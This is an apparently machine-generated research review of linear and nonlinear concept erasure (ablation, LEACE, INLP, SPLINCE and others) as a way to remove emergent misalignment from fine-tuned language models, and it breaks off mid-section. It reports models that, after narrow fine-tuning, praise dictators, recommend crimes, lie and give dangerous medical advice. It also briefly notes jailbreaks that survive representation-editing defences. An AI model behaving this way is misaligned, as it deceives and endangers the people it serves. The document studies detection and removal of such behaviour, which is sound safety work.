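# Can linear concept erasure remove broad misalignment without damaging capabilities?

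## Emergent misalignment and what it would mean to erase it

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned only on flawed computer code, or only on bad medical advice, unexpectedly begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions about money, politics or boredom.

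Researchers have since traced much of this change to a few directions in the model's internal activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found one in OpenAI's GPT-4o that they named a "toxic persona". This finding makes concept erasure relevant, an older family of methods that deletes chosen directions from a representation. It was developed to keep classifiers from using a person's gender or race. Whether it can also delete misalignment depends partly on how one measures misalignment and what one counts as deletion.

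### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). In each example, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, such as a database query open to attack or a file that anyone can overwrite, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, reports that the model also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

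The experiment included two control datasets. One paired the same user requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second control has the same assistant replies as the original insecure-code dataset, the code alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues proposed that the educational request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, whereas adding security holes without telling the user suggests malice.

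In later studies, models trained on the educational data sometimes gave misaligned answers too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data and again saw almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added text resembling the training prompts, which mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With the same added text, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller open-weight model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and judged 400 answers for each training run. The insecure-code runs gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational runs 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. The stated purpose of the code matters in some models, but an educational purpose does not reliably prevent broad misalignment.

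### How a judge turns answers into a rate

All of these percentages are based on scores from a second language model, which acts as a judge. The experimenter samples many answers to each open-ended question, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and asks the judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints the wording of the alignment scale, on which 0 means "completely misaligned with human values (harmful, dangerous, unethical)". The coherence scale runs from nonsense to clear, relevant text. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Without the coherence condition, a model that produces nonsense because fine-tuning damaged it could appear misaligned.

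Betley and colleagues reported that 20% of answers were misaligned on 8 questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had pre-registered. Both rates can be correct because each is an average over questions, and questions differ enormously in how much misalignment they draw out. In a misaligned model that Nadaf tested, the rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. The choice of questions therefore strongly affects the rate. No single factor can convert rates between question sets, because another model may fail on different questions. Nadaf calls rates from different question sets "not commensurable" and compares each rate only with a control from the same experiment.

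The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, exclude incoherent answers, refusals and answers consisting of code, then calculate the misaligned share of the rest. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, divide by all sampled answers. When they repeated the original recipe on an open-weight coding model, the same 400 answers gave a misalignment rate of 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers.

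That difference can become large when an intervention damages the model. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are misaligned and all 100 are coherent. An intervention then turns 60 answers into gibberish, and 8 of the remaining 40 are misaligned. The misalignment rate falls from 20% to 8% over all answers but stays at 20% among coherent ones. A paper claiming that erasure works therefore needs to report the share of coherent answers alongside the misalignment rate.

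Thresholds and judges vary as well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires a coherence score of at least 70, while *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) filters out only answers below 30. Wang and colleagues use 44 of the original prompts with a stricter grader, and resample whenever an answer is incoherent. Judges also make mistakes, though they may err toward undercounting misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment induced by examples in the prompt, human raters checked 320 answers. The judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that the humans called misaligned and passed 98.9% of the rest, so it was more likely to miss a misaligned answer than to flag an acceptable one.

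### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it has 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers. A "direction" is a particular pattern across those numbers, and the vector's component along that direction measures how strongly the pattern is present.

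Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers each layer uses to compute what it adds to the residual stream. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition, so that the layer uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. For a square matrix of width 5,120 and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 328,000 numbers instead of 26 million. The choice of method can determine whether there is much misalignment to erase. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of all sampled answers to the eight questions were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

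The usual way to find a misalignment direction is to subtract averages. One collects residual-stream activations on misaligned answers and on aligned answers, takes the mean of each group, and divides the difference by its length:

v = (m_mis − m_al) / ‖m_mis − m_al‖

Drake and Eberstadt build their direction this way from the answers of fine-tuned models. Nghiem and colleagues apply the same formula to a model that has not been fine-tuned, using system prompts that ask for opposite traits, such as being safe and having no safety constraints, so they don't need a misaligned model to start from. Both versions have the weakness that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups. If misaligned answers also tend to be shorter or ruder, v will partly represent brevity and rudeness.

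Ablation then removes the direction. For an activation h and a unit vector v, it computes

h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v is the component of h along v, and the formula subtracts that component from h. The result has no component along v, since h'·v = h·v − (h·v)(v·v) = 0. For example, if v = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Ablating a subspace repeats this for each of several mutually perpendicular directions. Steering instead adds a chosen multiple of v to every activation, regardless of its existing component along v.

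Ablation sets the component along v to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If aligned answers have an average component of 5 and misaligned answers 9, ablation moves both groups to a value that neither normally has. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to ablating the direction associated with refusing requests, and reports that one model produced nonsense after the ablation. Any edit to the activations may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Careful experiments therefore repeat the operation on a random direction or subspace of equal size, and count only the difference between the two results as evidence about misalignment.

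### Concept erasure in its first setting

The idea of removing a concept by removing a direction comes from research on fairness. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) describes a method for removing gender associations from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, while keeping the embeddings useful. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, motivate their work with automated decisions about credit, insurance and hiring. An encoder turns a text into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector to make the decision. The vector can reveal race even if the application form omits it, but the decision cannot depend on race if the vector carries no information about it.

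In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues turned this into a procedure for an already trained encoder. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its vectors, and project out the direction the classifier uses. A new classifier can often find another usable direction, so they repeat the step until none does better than guessing the most common label, and then call the attribute "linearly guarded". Finally, they retrain only the last layer, which makes the decision, on the cleaned vectors. Later, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) guarded gender about as well with a single projection based on group means, where the iterative method had used 35 rounds. *LEACE* (2023) gave a closed formula for linearly erasing an attribute while changing the vectors as little as possible.

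The single projection based on means resembles the ablation of a misalignment direction, but the setting differs in two ways. First, the classifier in the fairness case is simple and reads one fixed vector, so nothing downstream can rebuild what the projection removed, whereas a language model passes the edited activation through dozens of nonlinear layers, any of which may write the deleted component back. Second, the user of a language model wants to keep a whole range of abilities as well as the narrow task that the fine-tuning data teaches directly, while a hiring classifier has one main task, whose accuracy shows the damage. The narrow task in these experiments is writing insecure code, which nobody wants, but it stands in for the useful skill that a developer with partly bad data would hope to keep.

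### What "removed" can mean

A claim that misalignment has been erased may mean that a probe, a classifier trained on activations, can no longer find the concept in the model's representation. This result holds only for the kind of probe tested, and only if the probe was trained from scratch after the erasure. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder against a classifier that predicted race from the encoder's vectors, until the classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same vectors, reached 56.0%. *LEACE* notes that probes must be expressive enough relative to the network before their failure shows that the network cannot use a concept. A probe that succeeds does not necessarily show that the model is misaligned, since a model that can recognise and refuse a malicious request presumably represents malice somewhere.

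Developers will usually care more about behaviour, and would count misalignment as "removed" when the model's misalignment rate on a stated set of questions has fallen to that of an ordinary model. Further fine-tuning can also achieve this. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and fully suppressed the misalignment, by their measure, by fine-tuning it on 200 benign examples.

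The most demanding claim is durability, meaning that the behaviour does not return under further training or different prompts. Low rates of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions cannot establish this. The educational models of Dubiński and colleagues gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions, but a few sentences about class materials were enough to elicit them. Nadaf distinguishes suppressing a disposition from removing it, and argues that a claimed fix should pass a test of whether the disposition can be revived.

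### Where one can intervene

The same projection can be applied at three stages of a model's development and use. At inference, the operator removes the direction from the activations without changing the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does this for a refusal direction at every layer and token. The operator can later turn the projection off, but so can anyone else who has the weights.

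Editing the trained weights builds the erasure into the model. Replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W' = W − vvᵀW stops these matrices from writing anything along v, which has the same effect as ablating v at every layer and token. The edited model needs no special software to run, though later fine-tuning can change the weights again.

An intervention during fine-tuning acts before the misalignment has formed. Drake and Eberstadt project the misalignment direction out of the activations in a band of late layers on every forward pass of training, so the optimiser cannot reduce the training error by moving activations along that direction in those layers. They then switch the projection off and test the model without further changes. This is prevention rather than removal, and it requires a direction before training starts, either from an earlier misaligned model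 or from contrasting prompts. It suits a developer who already distrusts the data. Someone who discovers the problem in a finished model and does not want to retrain it can only use inference-time ablation or weight editing.

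## What the theorems on linear erasure guarantee

Edits to a model's activations, weights or training run are usually projections that delete some directions and keep the rest. Concept erasure theory shows that if two groups of activations have the same mean, no linear probe trained in the usual way can tell them apart better than a constant guess. Ordinary ablation of the difference in means makes the means equal. But this guarantee covers only linear probes on a single layer, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

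### Iterative nullspace projection

The procedure that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, starts from a trained classifier. For a concept with two classes, a linear classifier scores a vector x by w·x + b, where w holds its learned weights. Moving x perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. These perpendicular directions form the nullspace of w, and the matrix

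P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

projects every vector onto it. Afterwards w·(Px) = 0 for all x, so this classifier gives every vector the same score. INLP repeats the step with new classifiers until they fail, and its final eraser is the product of all the projections.

A small example shows why one round is rarely enough. Take vectors with two coordinates and two equally common classes, with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the means differ by (2, 0). Let the total covariance, computed over both classes together, be

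Σ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and the two tend to rise together. If each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts 0.8·x₂ because x₂ predicts the part of x₁ that is unrelated to the class. After projecting out (1, −0.8), this classifier no longer works, but the class means still differ by about (0.78, 0.98), so a second classifier can still predict the class. Projecting out the second classifier's direction removes the only remaining dimension, so INLP erases the entire space even though the class means originally differed along only one axis.

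INLP is similarly wasteful on real representations, though they have more dimensions. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional vectors, using 18 part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb as the concept. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

### A game between projection and classifier

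INLP never asks which projection would hurt classifiers most. It only reacts to the classifier it has just trained. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) optimises the two together in a method called R-LACE. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) states the objective compactly:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here yₙ is the class of example n, θ holds the classifier's weights, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. The classifier's only input is Pxₙ, where P must be a projection that deletes k directions. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it.

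R-LACE starts with a random θ and a random P, then alternates between several gradient steps on θ with P fixed and several on P with θ fixed. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so a gradient step on P leaves the permitted set. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains all weighted averages of projections of the chosen rank. After each step on P, it moves the matrix back to the Fantope. After the last cycle, it decomposes P into its principal directions and rounds it to a projection that deletes exactly k of them.

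In the two-coordinate example with k = 1, the best projection deletes only the first coordinate, whereas INLP deletes both. A gradient search does not prove that the projection it finds is the best one; the proof comes from a theorem about means.

### The condition for linear guardedness

*LEACE* defines linear guardedness in terms of loss. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. The paper then proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

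- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.

Equal class means imply guardedness because of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's expected loss on a class is therefore at least its loss at the class mean. When all the classes share one mean, a constant predictor that always gives the linear predictor's output at that mean does at least as well.

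For the converse, suppose that the means differ and start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights is then nonzero, so a slight tilt towards the difference in means lowers the loss. The covariance condition follows from a short identity for each class j, where Zⱼ is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise:

Cov(X, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[X | Z = j] − E[X])

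The identity also determines how many directions an eraser must remove. If C is the matrix whose columns are these covariances, an affine map r(x) = Px + b changes C into PC, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when PC = 0. The columns of C sum to zero because every example belongs to exactly one class, so k classes give at most k − 1 independent directions. That is at most 17 directions for BERT's 18 tags, compared with the 360 dimensions that INLP removed. For a binary concept such as misaligned versus aligned, the eraser only has to remove one direction, the difference d between the two class means.

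This explains why the single projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, which equalises the means in one step, could match 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the space less than INLP did, changing fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

The usual ablation of a misalignment direction is the same projection, so it already achieves linear guardedness at the layer and on the data used to compute the means. A more sophisticated linear eraser cannot make the concept less readable to a linear probe there; its only possible advantage is doing less damage. If the direction comes from another layer or from other data, such as contrasting system prompts, the theorem does not guarantee guardedness, because the means of the new activations may differ along some other direction.

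### LEACE and the smallest sufficient edit

Many maps send d to zero, including the useless one that sends everything to zero. LEACE picks the map that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC. From right to left, the formula centres the vector, whitens it, isolates the part that covaries with the concept, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector. *LEACE* proves that no affine map that achieves linear guardedness has a smaller mean squared change, whether measured by ordinary distance or by any other distance based on an inner product.

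For a binary concept whose covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Ablation and LEACE both move x only along d, but by different amounts. Ablation subtracts the whole component of x along d, while LEACE first estimates how much of that component must be removed.

In the two-coordinate example, the vectors are already centred and d = (2, 0). Ablation maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2. For LEACE, dᵀΣ⁻¹ is proportional to (1, −0.8), the same weights that the best classifier used. The map subtracts x₁ − 0.8·x₂ from the first coordinate and so sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.8·x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is

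E[(x₁ − 0.8·x₂)²] = 2 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + (0.8)²(1) = 1.36

Both maps send the class means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), so both achieve linear guardedness. LEACE keeps more because x₂ has the same mean in both classes but predicts part of x₁, which LEACE rebuilds after the erasure. An eraser that knew each vector's class could do better still by subtracting that class's mean, which moves each vector a distance of 1, but the class labels aren't available at inference.

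LEACE also avoids the problem that zero may not be a neutral value. It subtracts only from the deviation x − μ, so both groups end up with an average of μ. If aligned answers average 5 along a direction and misaligned answers average 9, an equal mix in the fitting data gives a μ of 7. Nine aligned answers for every misaligned one would give a μ of 5.4, which is closer to ordinary behaviour. The mix of fitting data therefore matters, even though the theorem holds for any mix.

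*LEACE* reports that, on BERT's vectors for short biographies, only the LEACE method reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but ran about a hundred times slower. After the LEACE edit, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### When ordinary ablation is already optimal

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ablation along the difference in means is the LEACE solution when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. Whitening then has no effect, so the two formulas are the same.

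Their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For a binary concept, the LEACE formula reduces to an orthogonal projection whenever d is a principal axis of the covariance, so that Σ⁻¹d points along d. For ablation to match LEACE, the overall mean must also have no component along d, because otherwise ablation shifts the mean and LEACE does not. In the example, changing the off-diagonal 0.8 to 0 would be enough to make ablation and LEACE coincide, even though the variances would still be 2 and 1.

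A residual stream is unlikely to satisfy this condition by chance, because features in a language model are correlated. A misalignment direction that also tracks rudeness or brevity, for example, will covary with many other directions. *MidSteer* describes standard ablation as a special case of LEACE, which is correct under the paper's assumptions, but on real activations standard ablation can be considerably more destructive than LEACE.

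### Equal means with recoverable classes

Even in one dimension, a nonlinear classifier can perfectly recover a concept that is linearly guarded. Suppose that all aligned answers sit at 0 along some direction, while half of the misaligned answers sit at +1 and half at −1. Both classes have mean 0, so the concept is already linearly guarded, C is zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. But squaring the value gives 0 for every aligned answer and 1 for every misaligned one.

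Even a simple threshold can recover some information about the labels. If the classes are equally common, a rule that labels every value above 0.5 as misaligned gets all the aligned answers and half the misaligned ones right, for an accuracy of 75% against 50% for a constant guess. The rule is linear, but the theorem does not apply to it because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would learn nothing from the same data. How much nonlinear probes recover from the activations of real models has to be measured.

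Linear guardedness can also leave biased decisions in place. In the biography experiment, *LEACE* compared how often the classifier identified professions correctly for women and for men. Erasure cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised it back to 0.158. One likely reason is that the theorem guarantees equal means for women and men only across all biographies, while the gap is measured within each profession, where their means can still differ.

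### The price of sparing a related direction

An operator who removes a misalignment direction usually wants to preserve other directions that may overlap with it, such as those that represent the model's ordinary assistant character. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) calculates how much of an overlapping direction is lost. If v is the unit direction to remove, u is the unit direction to keep, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, orthogonal removal of v leaves u with squared length 1 − ρ².

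A different linear map can delete v and leave u unchanged, as long as the two are not parallel. Such a map is oblique, meaning that it moves vectors at a slant instead of perpendicularly, and it must stretch some inputs. Because it deletes v and keeps u, it sends u − ρv to u. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²) and u has length 1, so the map stretches u − ρv by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²).

| Cosine ρ | Squared length of u left by orthogonal removal | Least amplification if u stays whole |
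|---|---|---|
| 0.565 | 68.1% | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 7.09 |

At ρ = 0.565, an oblique map is a reasonable tradeoff. At ρ = 0.99, the choice is between losing nearly all of u and magnifying any noise along some direction sevenfold. A more general bound in the same paper shows that compromises help only a little. At ρ = 0.99, any map that deletes v completely and never more than doubles a vector's length must still change u by at least 72% of its length.

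Samanta and colleagues also tested the extreme case in small autoencoders, networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. They placed features A and B in exactly opposite directions. Fitted LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but raised the average reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.044. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which guarantees that edits are small overall but not that any particular second feature is preserved.

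An experimenter can measure such side effects before relying on an eraser. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) applies LEACE to one concept and records the fraction of a second concept's probe score that disappears. The same test could show whether erasing misalignment also removes the representation of another concept, such as honest disagreement, but it only covers concepts that someone has thought to label.

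*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an eraser designed to protect a chosen task. Like LEACE, SPLINCE removes the directions in which the representation covaries with the unwanted concept. It also keeps the representation's covariance with a task label exactly unchanged. Among the projections that meet both requirements, it uses the one that changes the representation least.

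In the two-coordinate example, suppose the covariance between the representation and some useful label is proportional to (1, 1). SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged. These two conditions completely determine the map in two dimensions.

| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Task covariance (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, x₂) | 2.00 | (0, 1) |
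| LEACE | (0.8·x₂, x₂) | 1.36 | (0.8, 1) |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 1.40 | (1, 1) |

SPLINCE preserves the task covariance but makes a slightly larger edit than LEACE. Its advantage is larger when the concept and the task are closely related, because the other erasers then delete more of the task covariance.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice among such erasers stops mattering if one retrains a final linear layer on the erased vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the table, all three outputs contain only x₂, which a retrained layer can rescale by any amount. When a language model is ablated at inference time, its later layers cannot compensate in this way because they keep the weights they learned for unedited activations. SPLINCE should matter more in that case, although Holstege and colleagues found it less effective in middle layers or across many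 layers. It also needs a labelled task, and a general-purpose model has too many abilities to list.

### Does faithful erasure fail in the nonlinear case?

Since equal means are not enough, one could require the edited representation to be statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier of any kind could recover it. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this is infeasible without destroying everything else. According to its theorem, any non-constant map whose output is independent of the concept distorts the representation more than replacing every vector with the overall mean would. If that were true, complete erasure would always do more damage than discarding the representation.

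The proof expands the squared distortion of a map r into three terms:

E‖r(X) − X‖² = E‖r(X) − μ‖² + E‖X − μ‖² − 2E⟨r(X) − μ, X − μ⟩

The first term is positive for any non-constant map, and the second is the distortion from replacing everything with the mean. The theorem would follow if the third term were zero. Yang and colleagues argue that it is zero because r(X) is independent of the concept and therefore constant once the concept is known. This inference is wrong, because independence means only that r(X) has the same distribution in every class, and r(X) can still vary within a class.

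A counterexample with two coordinates shows that the general theorem is false. Let each coordinate be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and let the first coordinate be the class. Setting the first coordinate to zero and keeping the second gives a non-constant output that is independent of the class. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every vector with the mean. The third term, supposedly zero, equals −2.

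The worry is still partly right, because complete erasure does destroy everything in some cases. In the earlier example, the aligned answers are at 0 and the misaligned answers are at +1 and −1. Any fixed function of the value sends all the aligned answers to a single point. For its output to be independent of the class, it must send +1 and −1 to that point too, so only a constant function works. How much information remains after complete erasure therefore depends on how the model encodes the concept, which no general theorem can establish in advance.

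Finding a good nonlinear eraser is a separate problem. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Kernels let linear methods capture some nonlinear structure, but erasers that use them have so far protected poorly against kernels other than the one used to fit them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. The number of dimensions it keeps sets the trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving other information. Since this matching does not ensure equal means, the method can apply a form of LEACE first.

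Yang and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on their theorem. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, still worked on models trained with two representation-editing methods. In plots of the activations, a curved boundary separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones. This is a reason to doubt that linear erasure would remove harmfulness in those models, but it does not show whether the boundary is also curved for misalignment from narrow fine-tuning.

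### What happens in later layers

If all the activations at some layer were jointly independent of the concept, no later computation on them could recover it. Linear guardedness does not guarantee this. In the example with values at 0, +1 and −1, two neurons in the next layer can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which sum to 0 for aligned answers and 1 for misaligned ones. Once the layer adds this sum to the residual stream, the class means differ again and a linear probe can distinguish the classes.

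Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, can also bring back an erased concept. It multiplies quantities that come from different tokens, and the product of two vectors can be informative about the concept even when neither vector is. So a single linear edit at layer 20, for example, cannot ensure that layer 30 or the final answer is free of the concept.

*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept again at the input of every layer. The procedure fits and applies an eraser at the first layer's input, runs the edited activations through that layer, then fits a new eraser on the output, and so on through the network. It fits the erasers in sequence because each edit changes what later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model would use the wrong activation means and could leave part of the concept in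 place when applied together.

The size of each edit matters much more when erasure is repeated. INLP removes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers turns the output to gibberish. *LEACE* tested scrubbing on the LLaMA and Pythia language models, again with parts of speech as the concept, and measured the models' text-prediction loss afterwards in bits per byte. The comparison method, SAL, is an orthogonal projection. For a binary concept, it is the same as ablating the difference in means.

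| Model | No edit | Random subspace of equal rank | LEACE at every layer | SAL at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random erasure did almost no harm, so the models must rely heavily on the directions that covary with parts of speech. SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, does more damage than LEACE because it also harms correlated features. An experimenter who had used only SAL would have attributed all the damage to the loss of the concept. The same mistake is possible with misalignment directions, although the damage may be much smaller because erasing a binary concept removes one dimension per layer instead of 17.

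LEACE's oblique maps can lengthen vectors, which is a risk when they are applied at many layers. In early scrubbing runs, some models' activations grew without limit until the output was NaN. The remedy was to blend the LEACE map with the orthogonal one whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The blend still achieves linear guardedness, because both maps send C to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

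Scrubbing makes the class means equal again at the input of each layer, for text like that used to fit the erasers. Nonlinear computation within a layer can still use any remaining differences between the classes. *LEACE* calls for tests that target concepts much narrower than parts of speech and measure behaviour as well as prediction loss. It also raises the possibility of imposing the constraint during training, but does not determine whether the optimiser would then learn to encode the forbidden concept in a purely nonlinear form.

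## How much nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure

After LEACE removes all the information about a concept that linear probes can use, a small neural network can still recover the concept almost fully. In tests on tweets, biographies and language model activations, the amount that nonlinear probes could recover after linear erasure ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the concept and the model. Nonlinear erasers can reduce the accuracy of these probes to near chance, but they usually lose some other information too.

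In most of these tests, the fresh probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network whose hidden layers let it learn curved boundaries between classes. A second classifier predicts a useful label from the same vectors, to measure how much other information the eraser removed.

### Race in tweets and gender in biographies

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* includes a test on DIAL, a set of 176,000 tweets. Each tweet has a sentiment label, happy or sad, and a label called "race" that records whether the tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. An encoder trained for sentiment turns each tweet into 300 numbers. Both labels are balanced, so guessing is right half the time. The accuracies below are averages over five runs of a scikit-learn MLP.

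| Eraser | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE, then FaRM | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| LEACE, then KRaM | 53.0% | 65.8% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 15 dimensions | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 15 dimensions | 57.2% | 70.2% |

The probe scored 38 points above chance, and LEACE removed only 3.5 of those points. The nonlinear erasers removed most of the 38, but some of the combinations also removed useful information. The paper lists the chance level for sentiment as 33.3%, but it should be 50% because there are two balanced labels. Measured against 50%, LEACE followed by KRaM lost more than a third of the usable sentiment signal.

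FaRM and its kernel-based variant, KRaM, train a neural network, here with seven layers, to rewrite each vector. Training increases the number of bits needed to describe the vectors in each race class to a given precision, a measure from rate-distortion theory. This spreads the vectors out until members of a class no longer resemble one another.

LEOPARD, the projection method that the paper introduces, only deletes directions. It measures how far the distributions of the two classes still differ by the maximum mean discrepancy:

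MMD² = mean k(x, x′) within class 1 + mean k(x, x′) within class 2 − 2 · mean k(x, x′) across classes

Here k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the classes have the same distribution, a vector is on average as similar to the other class as to its own, so the sum is zero. LEACE leaves the earlier example unchanged, with aligned answers at 0 and misaligned answers at −1 and +1. The MMD² for that example is about 0.35 with σ = 1, so LEOPARD would keep searching for a better projection.

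On DIAL, LEOPARD has to delete many dimensions to remove race. When it keeps 150 of the 300, the probe still identifies race 82.8% of the time. Race must therefore affect the vectors in many directions, so a method that can only delete directions also loses information about sentiment when it removes race.

LEACE did even worse on gender. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, it reduced linear gender prediction to chance, but the MLP's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Applying LEOPARD after LEACE and keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions lowered the MLP's accuracy to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. FaRM and KRaM did worse than this combination on both measures, although they had beaten LEOPARD on the tweets.

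### How far to trust a probe at chance

A low probe accuracy may only mean that the probe is weak. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) warns that the usual scikit-learn MLP, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, underestimates how much information remains after erasure. The paper instead uses probes with five hidden layers, trains each one three times and keeps the highest accuracy. If the warning is right, LEACE may leave even more than the figures above suggest, and the near-chance results for FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD may overstate how much those methods remove.

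Their own eraser is an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the vector x into a code z, and a decoder d reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

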